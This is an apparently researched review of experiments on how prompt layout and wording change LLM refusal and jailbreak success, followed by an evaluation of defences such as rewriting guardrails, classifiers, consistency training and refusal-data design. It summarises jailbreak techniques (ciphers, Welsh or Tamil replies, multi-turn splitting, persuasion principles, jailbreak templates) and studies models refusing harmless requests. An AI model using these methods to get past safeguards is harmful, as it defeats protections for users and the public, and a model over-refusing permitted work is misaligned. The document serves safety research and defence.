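Few experiments vary layout and wording separately on the same requests and models. Two come close to a fair comparison, one on harmful requests and one on harmless ones. In both, layout and wording had effects of broadly similar size, and the effect of each depended on the other.

### The same text in one turn or several

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, propose a standard for models whose safety should not depend on layout. They link each input to another that has the same meaning and is equally harmful, such as an instruction in one message and the same text split over several. A model meets the standard if, for every linked pair x and y,

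response to x is safe ⇔ response to y is safe

This definition measures consistency rather than safety, so a model can meet it by giving harmful help with both inputs in every pair or by refusing everything. It is therefore useful only alongside the attack success rate (ASR) and the rate of false refusal.

The team gave eight models from 2024 or earlier harmful instructions in both layouts and told them to reply in a cipher, in Welsh or in Tamil. The average ASR was 21.0% in one turn and 24.1% in several, which makes the layout look almost irrelevant. But an average doesn't show whether the same prompts succeed each time:

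share that succeeds in at least one layout = 21.0% + 24.1% − share that succeeds in both

The total is 24.1% if every one-turn success also succeeds in several turns, and 45.1% if the two sets of successes don't overlap. In the second case, a developer who fixes every failure found in one turn will have fixed none of those found in several turns.

Of the prompts that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over multiple turns, 8.3% worked only in a single turn, and half worked in both formats. A single-turn test would have missed about two in five of the successful prompts.

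But that split may rest on very few prompts. The two percentages equal 5 and 1 out of 12, although totals such as 24 or 36 would give the same figures. The standard errors for Opus imply only about 40 to 100 prompts per condition. If there were 12 successes, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time. Random variation between responses could also explain some of the one-sided successes.

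The results for each reply language give clearer evidence that layout matters. A preview version of GPT-4 gave harmful help with 58% of the one-turn prompts that asked for Welsh and 4% of the multi-turn ones. With the cipher, its rate was slightly higher in the multi-turn layout, at 48% compared with 42%. The five models in this breakdown had an average ASR of 37% in one turn and 26% in several, but across all eight models the multi-turn average was higher. So the layout that looks more dangerous depends on which models and languages are averaged. The judge also gave refusals and failures to decode the prompt the same score, so some of the lower rates may reflect decoding failures rather than refusals.

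This experiment isolates layout better than most because the user's words stay the same. Layout is still not the only difference, since a conversation also contains the model's replies between the user's messages.

Earlier turns in a conversation still affect whether newer models comply. In Jordan's 2026 experiment, an earlier refused request raised compliance on some models and lowered it on others. That earlier turn added new content, though, whereas Broomfield and colleagues split the same text across turns.

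Other recent comparisons also change the content. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations exposed more failures than single prompts with the same harmful aims, but it generated the single prompts with a different method. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a multi-turn method may score higher because it has better prompts, a better rule for choosing the next step, or more tries. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) found that how a harmful aim is organised across turns matters more than matched increases in length or number of queries. None of these studies shows that dividing a fixed text into turns generally makes current models less safe.

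### Sentence patterns and exact words

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines the sequence of parts of speech in a sentence, such as adverb, verb, noun, which lies between layout and wording. Training data for one kind of task often repeats the same few sequences, so a model may associate a sequence with that task and give too little weight to the words. In the paper's harmless example, a model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gives the same answer to a nonsensical question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

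To test whether this affects refusal, they gave OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, 1,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak. They added text from a step-by-step reasoning or maths training task before or after each request. The text came in five versions, some of which kept the sentence pattern and some the meaning. Without added text, the model refused 40% of the requests.

| Version of the added text | Pattern kept | Meaning kept | Reasoning text before request | Reasoning text after | Maths text before request | Maths text after |
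|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonyms | Yes | Yes | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
| Antonyms | Yes | No | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Random words | Yes | No | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| Paraphrase | No | Yes | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |

The original reasoning text nearly eliminated refusal when it came first. A version with synonyms, in the same position and with the same sentence pattern and meaning, lowered refusal by only about 4 points, so the effect evidently depended heavily on the exact words rather than the sentence pattern. The versions with antonyms and random words lowered refusal more than the synonyms did, which neither the pattern nor the meaning explains.

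The position of the text also affected refusal. With the synonym version of the maths text, the refusal rate was 25.1% when the text came before the request and 66.2% when the same words came after it. Moving the text after the request raised the refusal rate in nine of the ten comparisons.

A rough comparison from the table shows that neither layout nor wording clearly mattered more on this model. Moving a text changed the refusal rate by 17.9 points on average, and replacing it with another version in the same place changed the rate by 17.3. Without the two versions that break the meaning, both averages are about 17 points.

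The paper's description of the maths results doesn't match its table. According to the text, the maths patterns also reduce refusal, though less severely, but in the table refusal rises in eight of the ten maths conditions. A summary row also marks rises of 8.2 and 25.3 points as falls. The figures above come from the individual conditions.

The experiment has other limits. The added text is an instruction for a different task, so it changes what the whole prompt asks for, and the team did not compare it with neutral text of the same length. The team also measured only refusal on this set, not whether the responses gave harmful help.

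*BreakFun* (Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas, 2025) also found, in an ablation on three open models, that a prompt's structure and the names used within it contributed similarly to attack success rate, at about 30 and 28 points.

### Changing one word

Replacing a single word in place keeps a prompt's layout almost constant. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) did this in *Which Words a Model Fears* with eight open models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless requests that each model refused, used the model's activations to find the word that contributed most to the refusal, and replaced it with a synonym. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that contributed little changed refusal by at most 2 points.

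Both replacements are changes of wording, so the effect of wording can be close to zero or nearly 30 points, depending on the word. The larger figure comes from a deliberate search for an influential word, so ordinary rewording would probably have a smaller effect.

The same team also inserted an alarming but irrelevant word into 321 harmful requests and tested them on Qwen3.5-4B. Refusal rose by 32 points with the word at the start, 18 with it in the middle and 30 with it at the end. In this test, adding the word mattered more than where it was placed, although placement changed the increase by up to 14 points.

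Models differ in the words they react to. Zhang and colleagues scored tens of thousands of words for each model, and the other models' scores correlated with Qwen3.5-4B's at only 0.36 to 0.76. People are also bad at guessing which words will lower refusal. The researchers chose 24 words they expected to reassure the model, and no group of them clearly lowered refusal. A study that relies on a few paraphrases written by intuition could easily miss the wording that matters.

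Paraphrasing a whole segment can change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested an opening that cited a lawyer's or a supreme court's authority for the request. This raised refusal, and so did paraphrases of similar length and style. For Llama, the number of refusals was almost the same with the paraphrases as with the originals. For Apertus, another open model, paraphrasing raised refusals from 34 to 57 out of 200 for the lawyer version and from 29 to 55 for the court version. The paper concludes that the claim of authority drives the effect, not the surface form. That is a fair reading of the direction, but the change in wording still added 12 to 13 percentage points on Apertus.

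*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) has a larger set of paraphrases, about 10,000 prompts grouped by intent. Researchers can use it to test whether a model refuses one harmless phrasing and accepts another. However, some paraphrases use milder or stronger key terms, which may change how a reader understands the request.

Grammar alone may also matter. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) rewrote harmful requests as questions about the past, and Broomfield and colleagues cite it as evidence that tense can affect safety. The models tested are from 2024, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. The experiment also isn't a pure test of wording, because a question about how people once did something can be a request for history instead of instructions.

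Refusal rates can miss some effects of wording. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that removing explicitly harmful terms from a request, while keeping its structure, changes the reason the model gives for refusing.

### Persuasive wording

The largest experiment on wording comes from Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help with making regulated substances. Some prompts used one of seven principles of persuasion from social psychology, such as an appeal to authority. Each had a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not use the principle. The total was

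3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 prompts × 500 repetitions = 126,000 conversations

Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. These rates count partial answers that left out key details, so they are not attack success rates. The team chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, which leaves more room for an effect than requests that models nearly always refuse.

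Part of this evidence for wording is also about layout. The largest increase in compliance, from 47% to 83%, came from the commitment principle, which adds an earlier turn with an easier request and its answer. The other six principles raised compliance by about 12 points on average.

Average compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57% across the seven sets, even though none used a persuasion principle and all asked about the same six substances. The sets differed in the situation they described and sometimes in format. This 38-point range is larger than the increase from any of the seven principles, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it comes from layout.

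The effect also varies with the model and the request. In the team's preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1% on GPT-4o mini, an older model. The later study used different models and harder requests, so its smaller effect alone doesn't show that models have improved. Persuasion can backfire. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, quotes Meincke and Shapiro as saying that when newer models detect a tactic, "compliance rates plummet".

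Appeals to authority can even have opposite effects in different studies. One raised compliance from 25% to 35% in this experiment, whereas the legal openings made small open models refuse more. These results don't contradict each other, because the models, the tasks and the kind of authority all differed, but they make it risky to predict the effect of a phrase from a study of other models.

### Where phrasing ranks among causes of false refusal

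In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared phrasing with other possible causes of false refusal. They gave 16 open models harmless classification tasks and told them to answer as one of 15 personas, such as a woman or a Muslim person. The tasks were to judge how two sentences relate logically, how polite a text is and how offensive it is. Each prompt used one of nine versions of the instructions.

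The team measured how far the refusal rate for a given model, task, persona or prompt version typically differs from the overall average. The choice of model made the largest difference, followed by the task, the persona and the prompt version. Average false refusal was 1.4% on the logic task and 14.7% on the offensiveness task, where it ranged from 0% for Qwen2.5 32B to 87.4% for Llama 2 13B.

Such a ranking depends on what the researchers include. Llama 2, from 2023, refused far more often than the other models, and without it the choice of model would probably seem less important. Some newer models almost never refused, so changing the persona or prompt could make little difference.

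The prompt factor also combines wording with layout. Its nine versions came from three phrasings and three answer formats. One format left the answer open, another asked for only a label, and the third also said the model had to pick one of the options. The paper's regression lets us separate the effects of wording and layout. This table gives the odds of a false refusal relative to the first phrasing in the open format.

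| | Open answer | Label only | Label only, must pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phrasing | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Second phrasing | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Third phrasing | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Starting from the first phrasing in the open format, changing either the phrasing or the format alone can cut the odds of refusal to about a fifth. Changing both cuts the odds to about a seventh, a much smaller reduction than the two separate effects would suggest. Phrasing matters much less when the prompt asks for only a label. Averaged over the whole table, format matters somewhat more than phrasing.

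The team's refusal detection may have exaggerated these differences. Its phrase rule counted any response that began with "no" and a comma or full stop as a refusal. The first and third phrasings are worded as yes-or-no questions, so a model could begin an ordinary answer that way, especially when it was free to explain itself. These two phrasings also had the highest odds of refusal in the open format.

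The regression also averages over models that reacted in opposite ways. Qwen1.5 32B refused 52.0% of the offensiveness prompts in the open format and almost none in the two restricted formats. Llama 2 7B refused 60.9% in the open format and 76.5% across all three, so it must have refused more when the format was restricted. The paper nevertheless describes fewer refusals in the restricted formats as the general trend and includes Llama 2 7B among its examples.

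### Why there is no fixed ranking

The experiments measure different changes, which makes their sizes hard to compare.

| Experiment | Change in layout | Change in wording | What else may matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broomfield and colleagues | From one turn to several: ASR changes by −54 to +14 points | Not tested | The model's replies between turns |
| Shaib and colleagues | Moving added text: refusal changes by 3 to 41 points | Using another version: 1 to 42 points | The added text sets another task |
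| Zhang and colleagues | Moving an inserted word: up to 14 points | Replacing an influential word: 3 to 28 points | A search picked the word to replace |
| Meincke and colleagues | Adding an earlier turn: compliance rises by 36 points | Other persuasive wording: about 12 points on average | The earlier turn adds content |
| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | Changing the format: odds of refusal fall by up to a factor of 4.7 | Changing the phrasing: up to a factor of 5.2 | The phrase rule may mislabel answers |

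Layout seems to matter more than wording in Meincke and colleagues' results, but less in Zhang and colleagues'. Neither result is good evidence for a general rule, because the researchers chose their prompt changes for purposes other than comparing layout with wording.

A deeper problem is that the effect of wording can depend on where the text appears. In Shaib and colleagues' data, the synonym version of the maths text lowers refusal by 15 points in one place and raises it by 26 in the other, so no single number describes the effect of the wording or of the placement. A researcher can average over many combinations, but the result depends on which ones the study includes.

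It is also hard to change a prompt's wording without changing its meaning. About a quarter of the harmful requests that Zhang and colleagues wanted to reword had a key word with no harmless-sounding synonym that kept the meaning. Even an irrelevant addition can change how a model interprets a prompt. When the team added alarming words to harmless requests, in 98.6% of refusals the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have been refusing a different request from the one the researchers intended.

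The kind of request can also reverse the effect of layout. Jordan ran a further test on six models, using prompts that had not been used to form the hypothesis. When a model had already refused a larger request, compliance with the next request rose by 20.5 points if it asked for an opinion or explanation, but fell by 11.7 points if it asked for something usable, such as a procedure. The test had only one response per condition, so it supports the difference in direction better than the exact sizes. Some layout effects depend less on the subject. Epifantsev and colleagues found that the multiple-choice format had the same effect inside the two models they studied for questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, although the models refused open questions on these subjects at very different rates.

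What the user asks for may matter more than layout or wording, since refusals almost disappeared when Jordan turned requests for usable material into requests for explanations. Jordan notes that the experiment still needs a control that changes the wording but asks for the same material. Without it, it is unclear how much of the drop in refusals came from the new request and how much from the new words.

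## Can models refuse consistently across layouts without refusing harmless requests?

No order, format or phrasing is safest on every model, so a developer can't solve the problem by picking one good layout. Users will also write prompts in layouts that the developer never tested. The developer can instead try to make refusal depend less on layout. A model that refused every request would meet that goal, so a remedy has to be judged on both how much it lowers the attack success rate (ASR) and how many harmless requests it blocks.

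### Restating the request in plain English

Safety training covers plain English requests better than unusual formats. Broomfield and colleagues used this to design a guardrail, a check that runs alongside the chat model. It works in four steps:

1. A model restates the whole input as a plain English instruction, without answering it.
2. The chat model responds to the restatement.
3. A judge decides whether that response is a refusal.
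4. If it is, the user receives the refusal. Otherwise the chat model answers the original prompt.

Broomfield and colleagues tested the guardrail on GPT-4o, which both restated the prompts and answered them. They used two kinds of image-based prompt that had worked especially well against it, along with harmless requests in the same formats. They compared the guardrail with NeMo Guardrails, a widely used Nvidia toolkit in which one language model moderates another's conversations.

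| System | ASR | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with the rewriting guardrail | 6% | 17% |
| The rewriting check by itself | 14% | 6% |

The two guardrails were about equally good at preventing harmful answers, but NeMo blocked far more harmless prompts. The rewriting guardrail's four-point increase in false refusals might be due to chance, since it amounts to only about seven of the 180 harmless prompts (90 requests in two formats).

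The last row shows how often the check lets a harmful prompt through or blocks a harmless one. If the check and GPT-4o made their mistakes independently, the combined system would have

ASR = 0.44 × 0.14 = 6%

false refusals = 1 − (1 − 0.13) × (1 − 0.06) = 18%

These are close to the measured 6% and 17%. They also suggest that most of the false refusals came from GPT-4o's own response to the original prompt, not from the check. The guardrail makes refusal of harmful requests more consistent, but it can't correct those false refusals because it passes the original prompt on unchanged.

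StrongREJECT both detected refusals inside the guardrail and scored the final answers. If it misclassified a harmful answer as a refusal, the system would send that answer to the user and StrongREJECT would score it as safe. The true attack success rate could therefore be somewhat higher than 6%.

The guardrail is also slow. A harmless prompt needs three model calls instead of one, plus a fourth if a model judges the refusal, and the user can't see any of the answer until the check finishes.

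A bigger worry is that the restatement may change the request's meaning, since nothing in the design prevents this. If a user asks for a summary of a news report on a bombing and the restatement asks how the bombing was carried out, the model may refuse a harmless task. If the restatement drops the detail that made a request harmful, the check passes it, and the chat model's own training is the only protection left.

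Broomfield and colleagues recommend that the model restating prompts be at least as capable as the chat model. Otherwise the chat model could understand and answer prompts that the restating model can't interpret. In their tests, models understood only 2.8% of image-based instructions in Welsh and Tamil. When a model can't read a prompt, it can't restate it, but it also can't help much with the request.

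They did not test the guardrail on ordinary text with its parts in a different order. It should work there too, since restating a prompt plainly removes most of its layout, but a long document would be hard to reduce to one instruction without losing information.

### Classifiers outside the model

Many services add a separate classifier that flags unsafe text before it reaches the model, after the model has answered, or both. A prompt can't make the classifier play a character, and a company can update it without retraining the chat model.

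Layout can still affect an input classifier, because it reads the prompt as the user arranged it. In tests by Chu and colleagues, Prompt-Guard stopped nearly all handwritten templates but missed many other methods, and the classifiers in *LongGuard* missed more unsafe text when harmless text surrounded it. An output classifier avoids this problem by reading the answer instead, but the prompt's layout can also affect the answer's form. The HarmBench judge, for example, missed three times as many harmful responses when they read like stories. Using both kinds of classifier can catch harm that one alone would miss, but it also adds another chance of blocking something harmless.

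A general classifier's categories may also be wrong for a particular product. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama Guard 3, whose elections category covers only false information about electoral systems and processes. It leaves out targeted political manipulation, which a public-sector assistant might need to refuse to help with while still answering factual questions about the same election.

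### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a wrapped prompt, such as a request inside a jailbreak template, the same way it already responds to the plain request.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a paper from Google DeepMind, compared two versions. In the first, the model answers the plain prompt, and the researchers then train it to give the same answer y to the wrapped prompt. For each pair, training minimises

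L = −log P(y | wrapped prompt)

The second version works on activations instead of answers. If h is the model's activation at a given token and layer during training, and h₀ is the original model's activation there for the plain prompt, training minimises the average over tokens and layers of

‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

The team applied this only to the shared tokens at the end of both prompts, because training on all positions was unstable. This restriction makes the method less effective when the jailbreak text comes after the request.

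Both versions use the model's own behaviour as the target, so a developer that changes its refusal rules can generate new training answers from the current model instead of rewriting an old dataset by hand.

The researchers paired plain and wrapped versions of harmful requests from HarmBench and kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain version but answered the wrapped one. That left 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on the model. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off. The last two rows are comparison methods.

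| Training | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildGuardTest | False refusal, XSTest | False refusal, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| Consistent answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 26.9% |
| Consistent activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
| Answers from an older model | 11.2% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 12.5% |
| Preference pairs | 3.5% | 8.1% | 16.3% | 36.2% |

Training for consistent answers nearly stopped the model from helping with ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, with added jailbreak text. It also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in jailbreak-style prompts. The harmless sets are small (86 and 105 prompts), but a 25-point rise is too large to be due to chance.

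False refusals increased less on the open Gemma models. On Gemma 3 27B, the same training cut the ASR on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%. False refusals on XSTest stayed at 7.0%, and those on WildJailbreak rose from 2.9% to 10.6%.

The choice of training pairs probably explains many of the false refusals. Every pair ended in a refusal, so the model saw jailbreak-style text only with refusals, much like the WildTeaming model trained only on harmful examples. The method would also let a developer add harmless requests in the same wrappers, with the model's normal answers as targets. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in suitable data would reduce the false refusals, but they did not test this.

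In a 2026 study, Gautam and colleagues trained five open models and found much smaller gains. They also added two methods, one of which makes the model's attention weights consistent between the plain and wrapped prompts. The average attack success rate on ClearHarm was 35% before training, 36% after training for consistent answers and 27% after training for consistent attention. On Gemma 3 27B, training for consistent answers raised the rate from 49% to 51%, whereas Irpan and colleagues reported a fall of 65 points on the same model.

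Irpan and colleagues tried a range of learning rates and kept the best result for each method, while Gautam and colleagues trained for a fixed 500 steps on data from only 65 to 175 harmful requests per model. So the method may work well only with enough data and careful tuning.

Consistency training can also make a model less safe. Qwen3-4B's ASR on ClearHarm rose from 6% to 27% after training for consistent attention. Irpan and colleagues warn that the method assumes the model already behaves well on plain prompts, and *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that it can worsen existing misalignment.

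In a test closer to layout, Gautam and colleagues also gave Gemma 3 27B biographical facts about a notorious person, placed before or after a question. Such facts can lead a model to adopt that person's views. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better alignment. The trained version of the model had learned to give calm, consistent answers when a user kept rejecting its replies.

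| Position of the facts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 52.6 | 62.5 |
| After the question | 77.8 | 48.0 |

Training reduced the gap between the two positions from 25 points to 15, so the model became more consistent by that measure. But its average score fell from 65 to 55, and its worst score fell too. The same training raised the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 49% to 87%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. The point scores measure alignment rather than refusal, but they show that consistency learned in one setting can make a model worse in another.

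### Why refusal training causes false refusals

False refusals from safety training depend partly on how developers write the training answers. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided these answers into a refusal statement, such as an apology, and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They trained base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

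| Form of the safety answers | Harmful requests answered, AdvBench | Harmful requests answered, MaliciousInstruct | False refusal, XSTest | False refusal, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 2% | 2% | 61% | 59% |
| Rationale, then statement | 2% | 4% | 40% | 46% |
| Statement only | 3% | 2% | 52% | 56% |
| Rationale only | 2% | 6% | 29% | 40% |
| Rationale naming the requested action | 4% | 5% | 20% | 28% |

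Removing the refusal statement from the training answers halved false refusals on XSTest. Moving it from the start of the answer to the end cut them by about a third, so layout matters in the training data as well as in the prompt.

Training without the statement made the models somewhat less safe on MaliciousInstruct, where harmful answers rose from 2% to 6%, and from 0% to 6% for Mistral 7B. On four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, however, the models trained on rationales alone did about as well as those trained on both parts.

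A fixed opening of any kind, not only an apology, seems to encourage the model to react to surface features of the request, which fits the evidence that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens. When Kim and Kim began every rationale with the same friendly thank-you instead of an apology, the model still refused 56% of the harmless XSTest requests. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one brought the rate down to 45%.

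Another experiment added the refusal statement only to training examples containing a particular word, such as "steal" or "money". The model then answered fewer harmless questions containing that word. The drop looks largest for "money", from 60% of questions answered to 36%. However, the share of "money" questions answered also fell to 42% when the statement was attached to any of the other four words, so the word itself accounts for only about 6 points of the 24-point drop.

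Developers who can't retrain a model can apply the same idea to examples in the prompt. With examples that gave only reasons, Llama-3.1-8B refused 19% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 48% when the examples also contained a refusal statement. But harmful answers rose by 2 to 3 points. Examples that give only reasons may be a better in-context defence than the apologetic refusals developers usually show a model.

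*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* looks at the requests in the training data instead of the answers. A harmful request usually also contains harmless parts. In the paper's example, someone asks for help making a fake testimonial video, and training pairs a refusal with the whole request, including the polite opening and the idea of making a video. The paper calls these harmless parts refusal triggers.

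To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training request and keep the rest. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these cleaned requests. After training on harmful requests mixed with general harmless ones, it refused 71.4%. The rate fell to 45.4% when the researchers rewrote the cleaned requests to be much less like the originals. The model was therefore more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled its harmful training data.

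The remedy is to use the cleaned requests as the harmless part of the training data, paired with helpful answers.

| Harmless training data | False refusal, general chat | False refusal, school maths | False refusal, alarming-looking requests | ASR, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5.0% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 general examples | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
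| 248 cleaned requests | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

With general examples, the model refused nearly all school maths problems. The 248 cleaned requests almost entirely prevented this but raised the ASR. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* describes the resulting false refusals as below the level before safety training, but according to the figures, most remained well above it. Both measures rely on lists of refusal phrases, so the ASR may count some useless answers as harmful.

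The two harmless datasets differ in size as well as content, but a further test supports the explanation based on content. When the researchers trained on rewritten versions of the cleaned requests that were less like the harmful ones, false refusals in general chat rose from 21.1% to between 54.6% and 60.3%.

### Training on pairs near the boundary

If harmless requests that resemble harmful ones cause the most trouble, a training set should contain many of them. López-Ávila and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda but still answer ordinary political questions.

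They generated about 40,000 harmful prompts that varied in length, style, phrasing and the kind of person asking. The model then wrote its own refusals. On the first attempt, 19.9% of the prompts produced no acceptable refusal. These may be the hardest examples, so instead of dropping them, the team tried again with stronger instructions until only 0.2% were left.

Training on these refusals alone raised the model's refusal of harmful political requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. The average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. Someone looking only at the safety scores would have chosen this model, but its false refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

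The team then added pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that shared a topic but differed in what the user wanted. They tested the model on 1,539 new pairs.

| | Harmful half refused | Harmless half refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without paired training data | 91.9% | 32.9% |
| With paired training data | 87.7% | 4.2% |

The model wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless requests but failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones. Its sensitivity (d' in signal detection theory) rose from 1.8 to 2.9, so it had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as less ready to refuse.

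In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues also found fewer false refusals on XSTest when the model had written the harmless answers itself (5.2%) than when the answers came from elsewhere (15.2%).

These results come from one topic and one small model, and the training sets were not perfectly matched. WildJailbreak's harmless examples had a similar effect on a wider range of topics, which makes the general finding more credible. Neither dataset was designed to vary the order of a prompt's parts while keeping the words the same. To make refusals consistent across layouts, a developer could put both the harmful and the harmless prompt from each pair into every layout, so that layout doesn't predict whether the model should refuse.

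### What a system prompt can change

Rewriting the system prompt takes much less work than retraining, but it mostly makes a model more likely or less likely to refuse requests of every kind. Gupta and Tanwisuth showed this by changing only the system prompt. They wrote eight kinds of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification. Each kind had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with instructions for doubtful cases.

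All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt prioritised refusal than when it prioritised answering. The average criterion c, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, was 0.30 with the first kind of prompt and 0.55 with the second. A model with a typical d' of 2.37 would therefore refuse about 81% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones with the first kind, compared with 74% and 4% with the second.

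Clearer instructions had the same kind of effect. The average c fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.36 with the most detailed ones, while d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. The kind of prompt affected d' slightly, but the direction varied by model.

A system prompt can also lead a model to ask for clarification instead of answering or refusing. Prompts that prioritised clarification raised the share of responses asking for it from 32% to 47%. However, the judge was a small model that was given only the responses, and its labels matched a human rater's on 69% of a sample of 105. The results for the three proprietary models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) are also less certain because their samples were small.

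A stricter system prompt makes sense when helping with a harmful request would do much more damage than refusing a harmless one. It is a poor fix for a layout that makes harm harder to recognise, because it will also block harmless requests in every other layout. If the layout leaves no way to decline, adding a refusal option is a more direct solution.

### A testing routine for developers

The design that Gupta and Tanwisuth used for system prompts also works for layout. A developer pairs each request in a fixed harmful set with a harmless one on the same topic. The developer then puts every request into every layout the product uses, plus a few that users might write, such as instructions after a document instead of before it. The wording should stay the same across layouts where possible, and a second set of wordings will show whether the results depend on one phrasing.

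Comparing layouts requires the usual controls: the same number of tries and the same judge for each layout, a human check of some responses from each, and a repeat run of one layout to measure chance variation.

The average across layouts is not enough. This invented example shows a product with four layouts before and after a safety fix.

| | ASR before | ASR after | False refusal before | False refusal after |
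|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout 1 | 2% | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| Layout 2 | 3% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Layout 3 | 4% | 3% | 3% | 8% |
| Layout 4 | 19% | 5% | 4% | 21% |
| Average | 7% | 3% | 4% | 12% |
| Worst | 19% | 5% | 5% | 21% |
| Spread (highest minus lowest) | 17 points | 3 points | 2 points | 13 points |

Before the fix, the average ASR of 7% hides a serious problem with layout 4. Afterwards, the ASR is low in every layout, but refusals of harmless requests have become inconsistent, and the model refuses one in five of them in layout 4. Reporting only the ASR would miss these refusals and make the fix look successful.

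If a team tests many layouts, the worst result will partly reflect chance. Suppose 20 layouts all have a true ASR of 5%, and the team tests each one on a separate set of 200 requests. The highest measured rate will typically be about 8%. The team should therefore test the worst layout again on new requests before treating it as a real weakness. It should also repeat the whole routine whenever the model, the system prompt or the safety filter changes.
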